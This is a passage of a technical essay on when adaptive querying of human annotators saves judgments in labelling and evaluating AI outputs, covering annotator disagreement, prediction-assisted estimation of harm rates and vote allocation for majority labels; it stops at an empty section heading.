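# When adaptive querying of human judges helps and when disagreement defeats it

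## Items, annotators and what a query is meant to learn

Developers of AI systems ask people to judge their systems' outputs, such as whether an answer is harmful, which of two replies is better, or whether a summary is accurate. Judgments gathered to train, test or monitor a system are oversight data. They are expensive, and several fields, from educational testing to machine learning, have developed ways to collect them selectively. Adaptive querying uses the answers already collected, or a model's predictions, to choose what to ask next and whom to ask.

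Suppose a chatbot team has a log of several hundred thousand answers and worries that some are harmful. The team can afford 10,000 human judgments, which cost $50,000 at $5 each, the illustrative price in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026). The next version of the chatbot will need a new round of judgments. The team could show 10,000 answers to one person each, or 1,000 answers to ten people each. It could also show 2,000 answers to three people each and save the remaining 4,000 judgments until it sees which answers they disagree on.

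Each chatbot answer in this example is an item, one thing that a human judges. In other projects, an item is a pair of answers to compare. An annotator is a person who judges items, and a model judge is a language model that does the same work. The budget is the total number of human judgments the team can buy. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) writes it as N × K, for N items with K judgments each, which fits any plan that gives every item the same number of judgments.

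A fixed design settles who judges what before any answer arrives, usually by random sampling. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used one in *First, do NOHARM*, on about the scale of the example. They drew up 4,249 things a doctor might do in a set of real consultation cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each for benefit and harm without seeing one another's ratings, which made 12,747 annotations. Every option received three annotations, whether the physicians agreed exactly or were far apart. An adaptive plan might have sent the third physician only the options on which the first two differed. But Wu and colleagues count a harm as severe only when all three raters say so, so the adaptive plan would have changed what "severe" means.

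### What can be adapted

The designer chooses which items to ask about, how many judgments to collect for each, and which annotators to ask. A classifier might sort the log first, so that people mostly read the answers it flags as suspicious or cannot classify. The designer might collect a second and third judgment only where the first leaves doubt. The right annotator may also depend on the question, such as a pharmacist for drug doses or someone from the insulted group for insults.

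Real systems mix these. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a quality-control procedure that starts from an existing label. At each step the procedure can accept the label, ask another judge to check it, obtain a fresh label that may replace it, send the item to an arbitrator for a final ruling, or leave it unresolved. These options differ in price and in what they can reveal, so the best next step depends on the answers so far and the money left. A fixed design, which makes no such choices along the way, is simpler to run and analyse, and all its questions can go out on the same day.

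### What the answers are for

No rule for choosing queries is good in general, because teams buy judgments for different purposes. Let pᵢ be the share of the annotator population that would call item i harmful. A team might want any of the following.

1. An average rate. How much of what the chatbot writes is harmful? Here no single item matters for its own sake. The team still has to say which average it means. If three people in ten would object to every answer in the log, the mean of the pᵢ is 30%, while the share of answers that most people find harmful is zero.
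2. Each item's majority label, the answer most people in the annotator population would give. For a yes-or-no question this comes down to whether pᵢ lies above one half. A team needs it when it must keep or delete each answer, or when it is writing an answer key.
3. Each item's label distribution, the shares of the population that would give each answer. With two possible answers this is pᵢ itself. An answer that 45% of people find harmful and one that 5% find harmful have the same majority label, and a team may want to treat them differently.
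4. The ability of a person or a system. Is the new chatbot safer than the old one? Can this annotator recognise dangerous medical advice? The items now work like exam questions. Wu and colleagues used their physicians' ratings in this way, to score both AI systems and 101 generalist doctors.
5. The accuracy of a trained model. Nobody will read the whole log, so the team wants a classifier to screen it. A label is then worth whatever improvement it brings to the classifier. Training a model on items that a rule has chosen, rather than on a random sample, is active learning.

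A rule that works for one of these targets can fail for another. Suppose the team asks three people about each answer and asks more only if they disagree. This is sensible for majority labels, since it saves money on clear items and spends it on close ones, but it is misleading for label distributions. If one person in five finds an answer harmful, the first three people will all call it safe about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The team will then record the correct majority label, but also a false distribution in which nobody objects.

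Concentrating judgments on divisive items also makes averages harder to estimate. If 1,800 of 2,000 answers strike everybody as safe and the other 200 divide people evenly, the true average of pᵢ is 5%. A team that buys three judgments for every clear item and 23 for every divided one spends exactly 10,000. About 2,300 of those judgments will be "harmful", so pooling them all gives a rate of 23%. Averaging within each item first and then across items corrects the error. But 4,600 judgments, nearly half the budget, have still gone to a tenth of the items, when the same money could have covered more of the log.

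Active learning distorts the average more severely because it changes which items get labelled at all. A rule that selects chatbot answers near the classifier's borderline will collect few that are plainly harmless, so the harm rate among the labelled items is not the chatbot's harm rate. Reweighting cannot correct for answers that had no chance of being selected.

The best fixed design also depends on the purpose. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice between more items and more people per item to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000 people can try one meal each or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals. They advise favouring more items when the aim is to check a model against the majority vote, and more people per item when the aim is to capture the range of opinion.

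### Why annotators disagree

Suppose ten people judge one chatbot reply and five of them call it harmful. In models of voting, an item's difficulty is how close its answers are to an even split, so this item has the maximum difficulty. We can't tell from the split alone why the item is difficult. Human disagreement, the variation between people's answers to one item, has several causes, and how useful an eleventh answer would be depends on the cause.

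Some disagreement comes from careless slips. An annotator may be tired, click the wrong button, or rate the user's prompt instead of the chatbot's response. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the last of these among the "operational failures" of safety rating. Slips are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though some of those reversals may have been changes of mind. Random slips average out. If each person errs independently one time in five, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of nine about 98%.

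Other items are hard but have an answer. Whether a recommended drug is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys is a question of fact, but a layperson may have to guess. Wu and colleagues' cases are also of this kind. Each began as a question that a primary-care doctor felt the need to send to a specialist, yet on the options that the expert panel judged clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point band of a nine-point scale 95.5% of the time. More answers help with such items as long as people lean even slightly towards the truth, though a better-informed annotator may help more than several extra votes.

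Ambiguous questions are a different case, because the annotators are not all answering the same question. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy against "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether quoting such language to teach about it counts. The question "Is this harmful?" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify who might be harmed. The image-safety study *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked separately about harm to the rater and harm to others, and the gap between the two scores varied across demographic groups. Sometimes the instructions are clear but the item is incomplete. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the annotator may have no way of knowing. Extra votes will measure the confusion more precisely, but to remove it the team has to rewrite the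 question or supply the missing context.

People also differ from one another in stable ways. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, all in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. It was called unsafe by 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters. These groups are small, but inattention is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, and a team that drew all its annotators from one group would probably have recorded a different majority label from a team that drew on the other. A team must therefore decide whose judgment counts when it chooses the "annotator population" in the definitions above,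 and it cannot settle that choice by collecting more data.

Ambiguity is often hard to distinguish from a difference of values, as Oesterling and colleagues concede. Deciding what "offensive" covers, for example, means taking a side in a disagreement over values.

Finally, annotators may all make the same error. They then agree with one another, and the error appears only when their labels are compared with the truth or with the judgments of a better-informed group. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave members of the public medical advice from a language model, including answers that a panel of four physicians had marked as low in accuracy. The participants found those answers valid and trustworthy, to about the same degree as answers written by doctors, and said they were inclined to follow them. A team that hired such raters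 to screen medical answers could collect ten votes of "safe" on a dangerous one, and any stopping rule based on agreement would end the querying early. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in preference data, where several judges may favour the longer of two responses because it is longer, and a method that counts their votes as independent evidence assigns increasing confidence to the wrong label.

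*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), a study based on 132 publications and ten interviews, divides the problems differently. It lists error, ambiguity, impossibility (its term for items that lack the needed information), subjectivity, and a mismatch between the annotators and the people whose views the task requires. This list sorts problems by remedy. A team with a limited budget also needs to know whether more answers would bring it closer to its target, and slips and hard factual questions differ from the other problems in this respect.

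### Signal, noise and the single true answer

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on active learning and on disagreement, generalizes this contrast. It uses "label variation" for all the observed differences between labels on the same item, and splits it into signal, which is variation that is plausible given the subjectivity or ambiguity of the task, and noise, which is error. In harm rating, slips and wrong guesses at factual questions are noise, while different readings of a vague policy and lasting differences of outlook are signal. The scheme doesn't cover errors that all annotators share, because they produce no variation.

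Most active learning makes no use of disagreement between annotators as a signal. In the standard loop, as Gruber and colleagues describe it, a developer trains a model on the available labels, uses a scoring rule to pick new items from an unlabelled pool, obtains their labels from an "oracle", and repeats until the money runs out or the model is accurate enough. The loop relies on three assumptions: every item has a single true label, the oracle reports it without noise, and all items are equally hard or costly to label. Researchers have relaxed the second and third many times, with annotators of varying accuracy and prices that depend on the item, but they have mostly kept the first.

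The same assumption runs through the theory of crowdsourcing. In a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which Xu and Jurgens treat as the foundation of much later work, item i has one hidden label zᵢ and annotator j has a personal pattern of errors aⱼ. The probability of any answer depends only on those two quantities. This is a fair description of the drug-dose question but not of the lynching-tree conversation, because the model can represent a lasting difference of outlook only as unreliability in one or more annotators. The assumption also affects spending, because a rule that buys votes until the true label emerges can spend heavily on an item that has no true label.

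It would help to know in advance which kind of disagreement an item will provoke, but Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers reason in a circle. They take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement to excuse. Homan and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem when screening their raters. One warning sign was an unusually high rate of disagreement with everyone else, which both a careless rater and a thoughtful dissenter would show, so they inspected the response patterns by hand before removing 31 people.

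Asking the same person about the same item twice can partly separate careless answers from settled views. Somebody who answered carelessly will often change the answer, while somebody with a settled view will tend to repeat it. But the method uses judgments that could have gone to new items, and people may also repeat their mistakes. Few teams have tried it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, reported such a check.

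## Estimating an average: sampling where predictions are likely to be wrong

Estimating an average has the cleanest theory of the five purposes. Suppose the chatbot team's log holds 400,000 answers and the team wants the mean of the pᵢ, the rate at which people would call those answers harmful. Its 10,000 judgments cover one answer in 40. A classifier or a model judge can label the whole log cheaply, but an average of those labels keeps all the model's systematic mistakes, however long the log is. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines the two sources. The team uses predictions for the whole log, corrects them with human judgments, and asks people mostly about the answers where the predictions are likely to be wrong.

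### Correcting the predictions

Write f(Xᵢ) for the model's prediction on item i (1 for harmful, 0 for safe, or a probability in between) and Yᵢ for the answer of a randomly chosen annotator. For each item the team flips a weighted coin that comes up "ask" with probability π(Xᵢ). The result is ξᵢ, which is 1 for "ask" and 0 for "skip". The estimate over n items is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) · ξᵢ/π(Xᵢ) ]

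Every item contributes its prediction. The second term is the prediction's error, which the team observes only for the items it asks annotators about. Dividing by π(Xᵢ) scales up the observed errors to make up for the unobserved ones. An error on an item that had a 1 in 40 chance of selection counts 40 times, so if the model predicted 0 and the annotator says 1, the sum rises by 40. Since ξᵢ/π(Xᵢ) averages one, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, provided every item had some chance of selection. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) traces the formula to survey sampling in the 1970s.

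An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If π is the same for every item, the predictions help only when their mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the human judgments. This condition is hard to meet when harms are rare. If 3% of answers are harmful, the variance is about 0.03, and a classifier that gets 5.8% of answers wrong makes the estimate noisier than using no classifier. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) also counts the price of the model's ratings, which makes the condition slightly stricter. When a model doesn't meet it, the paper's best fixed-rate policy is to have the expensive rater judge every item.

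### The best rule and what it saves

The variance of the estimate is

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) ( Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f(X))² · (1/π(X) − 1) ] )

Let e(x) be the root mean squared prediction error for items with features x, so that e(x)² = E[(Y − f(X))² | X = x]. The sampling rule affects the variance only through E[e²/π], which is large if items with large errors are unlikely to be selected.

The team wants to minimise E[e²/π] while keeping the average of π at b, the share of the log it can send to judges, here 2.5%. A small increase in an item's π lowers its term at the rate e²/π². If this rate were higher for one item than for another, moving some probability to the first from the second would lower the average, so at the optimum e²/π² is the same for every item and π is proportional to e. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation, as Ma and Candès (2026) note in *Optimized Labeling Resource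 Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*.

Under this rule π = b·e/E[e], and E[e²/π] comes to (E[e])²/b. Uniform sampling, with π = b, gives E[e²]/b. Uniform sampling is therefore worse by the factor

E[e²] / (E[e])² = 1 + (standard deviation of e / mean of e)²

The fraction in the last bracket is the coefficient of variation of e, which measures how unevenly the model's errors are spread across items. A uniform design needs this factor times as many judgments to reach the same precision.

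Suppose the classifier gets 2% of labels wrong on nine-tenths of the log and 40% wrong on the rest. With yes-or-no predictions, e² is the error rate, so e is 0.14 on the easy answers and 0.63 on the hard ones. Then E[e²] = 0.058, (E[e])² = 0.0363, and the ratio is about 1.6. The best rule gives each easy answer a 1.9% chance of being judged and each hard one an 8.3% chance, so about a third of the judgments go to the hard answers. If 10% of the answers are harmful, 10,000 judgments without a classifier give a standard error of 0.30 percentage points. Adding the predictions lowers it to 0.24, and adding the best sampling rule lowers it to 0.19. With the predictions in use, about 6,300 judgments allocated by the best rule give the same standard error as 10,000 allocated at random.

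The saving is sensitive to how the errors are spread, as a few other cases show.

| Model's error rate | Ratio | Judgments saved |
|---|---|---|
| The same on every item | 1 | None |
| 10% on half the items, 30% on the other half | 1.07 | 7% |
| 2% on 90% of items, 40% on the rest | 1.6 | 37% |
| Zero on 90% of items, 40% on the rest | 10 | 90% |

The ratio does not depend on the overall level of error. A model that is wrong 2% of the time on every item and a log in which every item is a coin flip both give a ratio of 1, so adaptive sampling saves nothing in either case. Angelopoulos and colleagues reach the same result by analyzing costs. Their best active policy becomes their best random one when the cheap rater's expected error is the same on every item. Even a threefold difference in error rates saves little, because the rule depends on their square roots. Large savings require a model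 that is nearly always right on most of the log, and some way to find the rest.

Zrnic and Candès compared active sampling with uniform sampling on real data, using the same predictions for both. One target was the share of Americans who approved of each candidate's messaging after the 2020 presidential election, in a Pew Research Center survey. Here the "items" are people, and a model predicts each person's opinion from age, education, party and so on. Active sampling needed about 25% fewer responses than uniform sampling, a ratio of about 1.3. It reduced the number of labels needed by 20 to 25% on a protein dataset, and by over 60% when estimating the relation between age and income in census data. The reduction was larger for income because errors in predicting income vary far more than errors on a yes-or-no question, and because some people influence a regression slope more than others.

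The same experiments produced larger savings, such as over 85% for Biden's approval rating, but these are relative to random sampling that uses no predictions. Most of that saving comes from having a model, which a team with a fixed design can also use.

### What disagreement does to the saving

The error e includes human disagreement as well as the model's mistakes. If f is a probability, then for a single item

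e² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (f − pᵢ)²

The first part is the spread of people's judgments, which no model can remove. The second is the model's error, which a better model would shrink. Even with perfect predictions of pᵢ, an answer that divides people evenly has e = 0.5, and one that 5% find harmful has e = 0.22. The evenly divided answer should therefore have 2.3 times the chance of being queried, whether people are divided over values or over the wording of a policy. This makes contested answers good places to spend money when estimating a mean, although they can be poor choices for training a classifier.

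In the earlier example, a team collected 23 judgments on each of a few divided items and got a worse average. The rule here instead gives each contested item a higher chance of receiving one vote, then weights the votes to correct for the uneven sampling. One vote per item is enough because a random annotator's answer is an unbiased estimate of pᵢ. It is not an unbiased estimate of the majority label, so a team that wants the share of answers most people find harmful can't rely on single votes.

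Disagreement concentrated on some items makes e more uneven and raises the possible saving, while disagreement spread evenly over the log makes e more even and lowers it. For the classifier with a ratio of 1.6, if annotators make random errors on 10% of all answers, the rate at which prediction and judgment differ rises from 2% to 11.6% on the easy answers and from 40% to 42% on the hard ones. The ratio falls to 1.06 and the saving falls from 37% to about 6%, so careful annotators help an adaptive design more than a random one. The errors also move the average itself from 10% harmful to 18%, which no sampling rule corrects.

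### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

Because e(x) isn't known in advance, designers substitute an uncertainty score, such as a classifier's probability for its less likely answer or a second model's forecast of the first one's error. If the score is too low where the model is wrong, dividing by a small π makes E[e²/π] large. Suppose a rule gives each answer in 5% of the log a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection, and the model is wrong on a fifth of those answers. These errors add 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.001 = 10 to E[e²/π], compared with 0.4 under uniform sampling. The estimate remains unbiased, but it depends on whether the sample happens to include a handful of answers that each have a weight of 1,000.

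In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) produced this failure on the Pew survey by training the predictor on a small dataset. They compared the methods by effective sample size, the number of uniformly sampled labels that would give the same variance. Over 500 trials, active sampling had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling, and it varied much more. Zrnic and Candès had seen a similar result with a model trained on just ten responses. Judging by their figures, active sampling then needed about a sixth more labels than uniform sampling. When they updated the model after every 100 responses, active sampling needed 30 to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

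Li and colleagues' remedy is to move part of the way back to uniform sampling. A parameter ρ runs from 0 (the active rule) to 1 (the uniform rule), and every value uses the same labelling budget. On a linear path, an item's chance of selection is (1 − ρ)π + ρb, the weighted average of its chance π under the active rule and b under the uniform rule, so it never falls below ρb. On a geometric path, the chance is proportional to π raised to the power 1 − ρ, which narrows the ratios between items' chances but doesn't guarantee that minimum. The team labels everything in an initial "burn-in" batch, which counts towards the budget, and uses it to estimate the model's errors. They then pick the ρ with the lowest estimated variance. If that estimate is consistent, the chosen rule's variance in large samples is no higher than that of either the active or the uniform rule.

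The geometric path did best on the Pew data, possibly because it corrects the usual score for yes-or-no labels. That score is the probability of the less likely answer, which for a well-calibrated model estimates the error rate, e², rather than e. Sampling in proportion to e² makes e²/π constant, so E[e²/π] equals E[e²]/b, the same as under uniform sampling, and the whole gain disappears. Halfway along the geometric path, the rule uses the square root of the score, which is optimal. An equal linear mixture also does well, with a ratio of 1.57 in the classifier example, where the maximum is 1.6. Some mixing is therefore worthwhile even with good scores.

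If the active rule is built from the estimated errors, it always looks optimal when judged by those same estimates, so the procedure picks ρ = 0 however poor they are. Li and colleagues therefore choose the ρ that does best under the worst set of mistakes in the error estimates, within a limit on the mistakes' total size. They set this limit by cross-validation. Poor estimates lead to a large limit and a rule close to uniform.

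They tested the method on five datasets:

- On the Pew survey, the robust rule was never worse than uniform or active sampling at any burn-in size. Plain active sampling lost to uniform when the burn-in was small and overtook it as the burn-in grew.
- On census income data, the robust rule beat both alternatives, while plain active sampling depended heavily on the quality of the error estimates.
- The other three were sets of texts that GPT-4o had labelled with a stated confidence: news articles for political leaning, online requests for politeness, and headlines for misinformation. The model was often overconfident, which made plain active sampling unstable. The robust rule was essentially never worse than either alternative, and in some cases much better than both.

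In a synthetic test with 7,000 items and deliberately wrong error estimates, 1,400 labels were as informative as 1,213 uniformly sampled labels under active sampling and 1,491 under the robust rule. The robust rule's gain over uniform sampling is only 6.5%, so when the error estimates are bad, its main benefit is avoiding the loss seen with active sampling. Its designers acknowledge that it also depends on a sensible allowance for mistakes in those estimates.

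Ma and Candès extend this idea by fitting a smooth curve from uncertainty score to sampling probability, so that no single bad score has much influence. They estimated how the odds of an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray differ between patients over and under 40, and their effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels collected. But their baseline uses no predictions, so this gain too comes partly from having a model at all.

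Independent coin flips also make the number of queries random. In the chatbot example, the count would typically differ from the planned 10,000 by about 100, which changes the cost by about $500. Skalnes and Oberst replace the flips with a draw of exactly the planned size and prove that in large samples the variance is never higher. The improvement is largest when the predictions are poorly calibrated. They also confirm that simple random sampling can beat both weighted designs if the weights come from a very bad predictor.

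### Annotators who accept the prediction

All of this assumes that Yᵢ is a human judgment. In many annotation tools, people see the model's label first and confirm or correct it. An annotator who accepts the label returns Yᵢ = f(Xᵢ), and the correction term is zero. If everyone does this, the estimate is the average prediction, with all its bias and a misleadingly narrow margin of error. An adaptive rule can make matters worse, because it uses these same labels to learn where the model errs. Where annotators accept wrong predictions, the model looks accurate, and the rule sends fewer queries there.

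Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why paying for accuracy does not solve this. Suppose that checking a label costs an annotator 50 cents' worth of effort and that the team pays a reward for each correct label. Checking earns the annotator an extra reward only when the model was wrong, so the reward must be at least 50 cents divided by the model's error rate. That is $5 if the model errs one time in ten and $50 if it errs one time in a hundred. They prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as the model improves. The proof covers spot checks, questions with known answers and bonuses for agreeing with other annotators.

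Their solution is to show annotators labels known to be wrong on a small random share of items, called sentinel tasks, and pay a bonus for each one corrected. With sentinels on 5% of items and a $10 bonus, checking earns an average of 50 cents per item, however good the model is. The estimator leaves out the sentinels and divides the correction term by both the share of items that are not sentinels and q, the share of model errors that annotators catch. In the cases Yin and colleagues solve, the best sampling rule is still proportional to e.

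The paper reports that the scheme cuts the budget by about 80% on the Pew survey and 70% on the protein data, compared with designs that pay for accuracy. Those figures come from modelled annotators, who weigh effort against money by a known formula, and they reflect a better payment scheme more than better sampling. The correction also needs the right q. If the team assumes that annotators catch 80% of errors but they catch only 50%, the correction removes only five-eighths of the model's bias. Annotators must also be unable to recognize the sentinels, so the paper suggests reusing genuine past mistakes of the model. A team that only wants an average can take the simpler option of hiding the prediction. The estimator doesn't need annotators to see it, although they may work more slowly without it.

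## Giving more votes to harder items

One vote per item is enough to estimate an average, but finding each item's majority label takes more. If 90% of people would call an answer harmful, three votes give the right majority 97% of the time. If only 60% would, the team needs about 65 votes to be right 95% of the time. A fixed design uses the same number of votes for both answers, while an adaptive one can stop early on the first and use the votes it saves on the second. The saving depends on how many items are close and how few errors the team will accept.

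### A model in which items differ

Dawid and Skene's model doesn't account for item difficulty, so it gives no reason to expect that one item will need more votes than another. In its simplest form, every item has a true label, and annotator j reports it with probability pⱼ regardless of the item (p now refers to annotators). This probability is 1 for an annotator who is always right and ½ for one who is guessing. A team that estimates these probabilities can give reliable annotators more weight. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that this weighting beat majority voting by 3.0 to 3.5 points with simulated annotators, none of them hostile.

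Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, start from an awkward consequence. Earlier work had proved that, under this model, a random assignment fixed in advance does about as well as the best adaptive scheme. Yet people who ran crowdsourcing projects kept reporting large gains from adapting. Khetan and Oh resolve the conflict with a generalized model in which items vary too. Item i strikes an annotator as harmful with probability qᵢ, and the annotator then reports that impression correctly with probability pⱼ. The chance of a "harmful" vote is

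qᵢpⱼ + (1 − qᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

The vote's lean away from an even split, which is twice this chance minus one, equals (2qᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1), the item's lean multiplied by the annotator's. Random variation in the average of n votes shrinks like 1/√n and must be smaller than the vote's lean, so the number of votes needed grows as one over the square of this lean.

This makes (2qᵢ − 1)², written λᵢ, a natural measure of how easy an item is. It is 1 when everybody has the same impression, 0.64 for a 90/10 split, 0.04 for a 60/40 split and 0 for an even one. The matching measure for the annotators is σ², the average of (2pⱼ − 1)². If three annotators in ten are always right and the rest guess, σ² is 0.3.

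### The saving from adaptive assignment

Two summaries of the items determine the cost. One is λ_min, the easiness of the hardest item. The other is λ, the harmonic mean of the easiness values, which is one divided by the average of 1/λᵢ. Suppose the team has m items and wants the average chance of a wrong label to be at most ε. Up to constant factors, Khetan and Oh prove that it needs these budgets:

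- with adaptive assignment, m · log(1/ε) / (λσ²)
- with fixed assignment, m · log(1/ε) / (λ_min σ²)

The difference comes from how the votes are spread. A good adaptive scheme gives each item votes in proportion to 1/λᵢ, so the average number of votes per item is proportional to the average of 1/λᵢ. A fixed scheme gives every item the same number. Errors fall exponentially as votes accumulate, but they fall most slowly on the hardest items, so with a strict error target nearly all the remaining errors are on those items. The fixed scheme therefore has to give every item as many votes as the hardest ones need.

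Adaptivity therefore saves a factor of λ/λ_min. Careless annotators lower σ² and raise both budgets, but they don't change this factor. But when a team estimates an average, careless annotators also reduce the saving.

Suppose clear answers have easiness 1 and hard ones, on which judges split 60/40, have easiness 0.04. A hard answer then needs 25 times as many votes as a clear one. If 10% of the answers are hard, the average of 1/λᵢ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, and the factor is 25/3.4, or about 7.4. If half are hard, the factor is 25/13, or about 1.9. If all are hard, it is 1, because there are no clear answers to take votes from.

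As hard items get harder, the factor by which adaptive querying reduces the number of votes needed rises only up to a limit. If a share h of the items has easiness λ_min and the rest have easiness 1, the factor is 1/(h + (1 − h)λ_min). It approaches 1/h as the hard items approach coin flips, so with 10% hard items it can never exceed ten. The number of votes needed, however, grows without limit, and no number is enough for an item with no majority. At a 51/49 split, a hard item needs 2,500 times as many votes as a clear one, so with 10% hard items the adaptive scheme uses over 99% of its votes on a tenth of the log.

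### When the error target is loose

The factor matters only if the team needs to get the hard items right. In the log with 10% hard answers, if annotators report their impressions faithfully, one vote per answer labels every clear item correctly and gets 40% of the hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 4%. A team that can tolerate 5% error needs only one vote per answer and gains nothing from adaptive querying.

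With a target of 1%, the error rate on hard items must fall to 10%, which takes about 41 votes each, so a fixed design must collect that many on every item. Khetan and Oh's bound for fixed designs changes in the same way. If the hardest group's share of the items is smaller than the target error rate ε, the team can get the whole group wrong and still meet its target, so the next-hardest group determines how many votes a fixed design needs.

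### Settling the clear items first

No one tells the team which items are hard. Khetan and Oh's algorithm finds out by working in rounds:

1. Sort the possible levels of easiness into groups, each half as easy as the one before, and start with the easiest.
2. Collect a fixed number of votes on every item still open, assigned to annotators at random. This number grows as one over the easiness of the current group, so it at least doubles from group to group.
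3. Compute a confidence score for each item. The program weights votes by the annotators' estimated reliability, re-estimates reliability from how often each annotator sides with the weighted votes, and repeats.
4. Permanently label the items whose scores are far enough from zero, and carry the others forward. The threshold is high enough that even a hard item which crosses it will rarely have the wrong label.
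5. Repeat the round until most of the current group has gone, then move to the next. In the last round, label everything that remains.

In a simplified version with two rounds, the team has 1,000 answers, 100 of them hard, and wants at most 1% errors. It first collects five votes on each answer and settles those on which all five agree. This settles all 900 clear answers and about nine of the hard ones, one of them wrongly. The other 91 get 40 more votes each. The total is about 8,650 votes and the error rate about 0.9%, whereas a fixed design would need 41,000 votes. The number of votes falls by a factor of 4.7 rather than 7.4 because the team needs five votes to recognize that an answer is clear.

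In Khetan and Oh's simulations, the full algorithm came close to the predicted factor. They used 1,800 items, split equally among easiness 1, 1/4 and 1/16, and a crowd in which 70% of annotators guessed. Here λ is 1/7, and the predicted factor is 16/7, or about 2.3. To reach an error rate of 0.2%, the fixed version of their algorithm needed 360 answers per item and the adaptive one 180. When three-quarters of the items had easiness 1, the predicted factor was 4.9 and the gap widened roughly as expected. But at 180 answers per item, 10,000 judgments would label only 55 items, so a crowd with that many guessers is a poor source of near-perfect labels.

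The simulations are needed because the proofs ignore constants. In the paper's guarantees, the constant multiplying the number of votes is at most 1/20 for the adaptive scheme and up to 1/6 for the fixed one. These guarantees alone would not show that adapting helps when the factor is only 1.9.

The theory also makes assumptions that a real project may not satisfy. The team must know in advance how reliable its annotators are on average and how easiness is distributed across its items. A real team would have to learn that distribution from a pilot. The proof assumes an oracle that reveals the average easiness of the items left in each round, although the simulations estimate it from the votes. Answers must be independent once q and p are given, so the algorithm cannot correct an error that annotators share.

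In this model, the true label is whatever the majority chooses, so a larger budget cannot correct a mistake that most people make. How often the majority agrees with a better-informed judge varies by task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German-language hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all the items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert is only one more judge, but the figures suggest that majority labels are least reliable on contested items, where an adaptive design spends most of its budget.

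### Stopping when one answer leads

Adaptive querying saves votes even when all items are equally hard, because by chance some items get a run of correct votes early while others get a mix of correct and incorrect ones. Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2016), in *Efficiency of active learning for the allocation of workers*, analysed the rule of always giving the next vote to the least certain item, which *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) calls the most common adaptive policy. Under this rule, each item collects votes until its answer is as certain as the budget allows. If annotators are equally reliable, this amounts to stopping when one answer leads by k votes.

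If each vote is right with probability p and voting stops when one label leads by k votes, the correct label's lead follows a random walk that ends at +k or −k. The final label is right with probability P = pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), and the average number of votes is k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1). If each vote is right 80% of the time, stopping at a lead of three gives 98.5% accuracy with an average of 4.8 votes. A fixed design needs nine votes to reach 98.0% and eleven to reach 98.8%. The λ/λ_min factor, which is 1 when items are equally hard, doesn't reflect this rough halving of the number of votes because it comes from results that hold only up to a constant.

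When items vary in difficulty, the two savings combine. Stopping once one answer leads by eight votes gives the right answer 96% of the time on an item that splits judges 60/40, after an average of 37 votes. A unanimous item takes eight votes. A fixed design needs about 75 votes on every item to reach the same accuracy on the 60/40 items.

| Share of items that are hard | λ/λ_min | Average votes with a lead of eight | Saving against 75 votes each |
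|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | 10.9 | 6.9 times |
| 50% | 1.9 | 22.5 | 3.3 times |
| 100% | 1 | 37 | 2.0 times |

The rule is simple and doesn't require knowing the whole difficulty distribution, but the designer still has to guess how evenly judges will split on the hardest items. Stopping at a lead of three votes looks safe for items that split 80/20, but it gives the right answer on 60/40 items only 77% of the time. The team also has to wait for each answer before deciding whether to ask for another, so in practice it would buy votes in batches and set a maximum.

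Manino and colleagues prove their comparison for annotators whose reliability is known and equal. They then simulated 1,000 items with annotators of varying and unknown reliability, on budgets of 2 to 20 votes per item. The adaptive rule still did better, by a larger margin than their theory suggested. Their model, like Dawid and Skene's, does not include item difficulty.

### Choosing the next item

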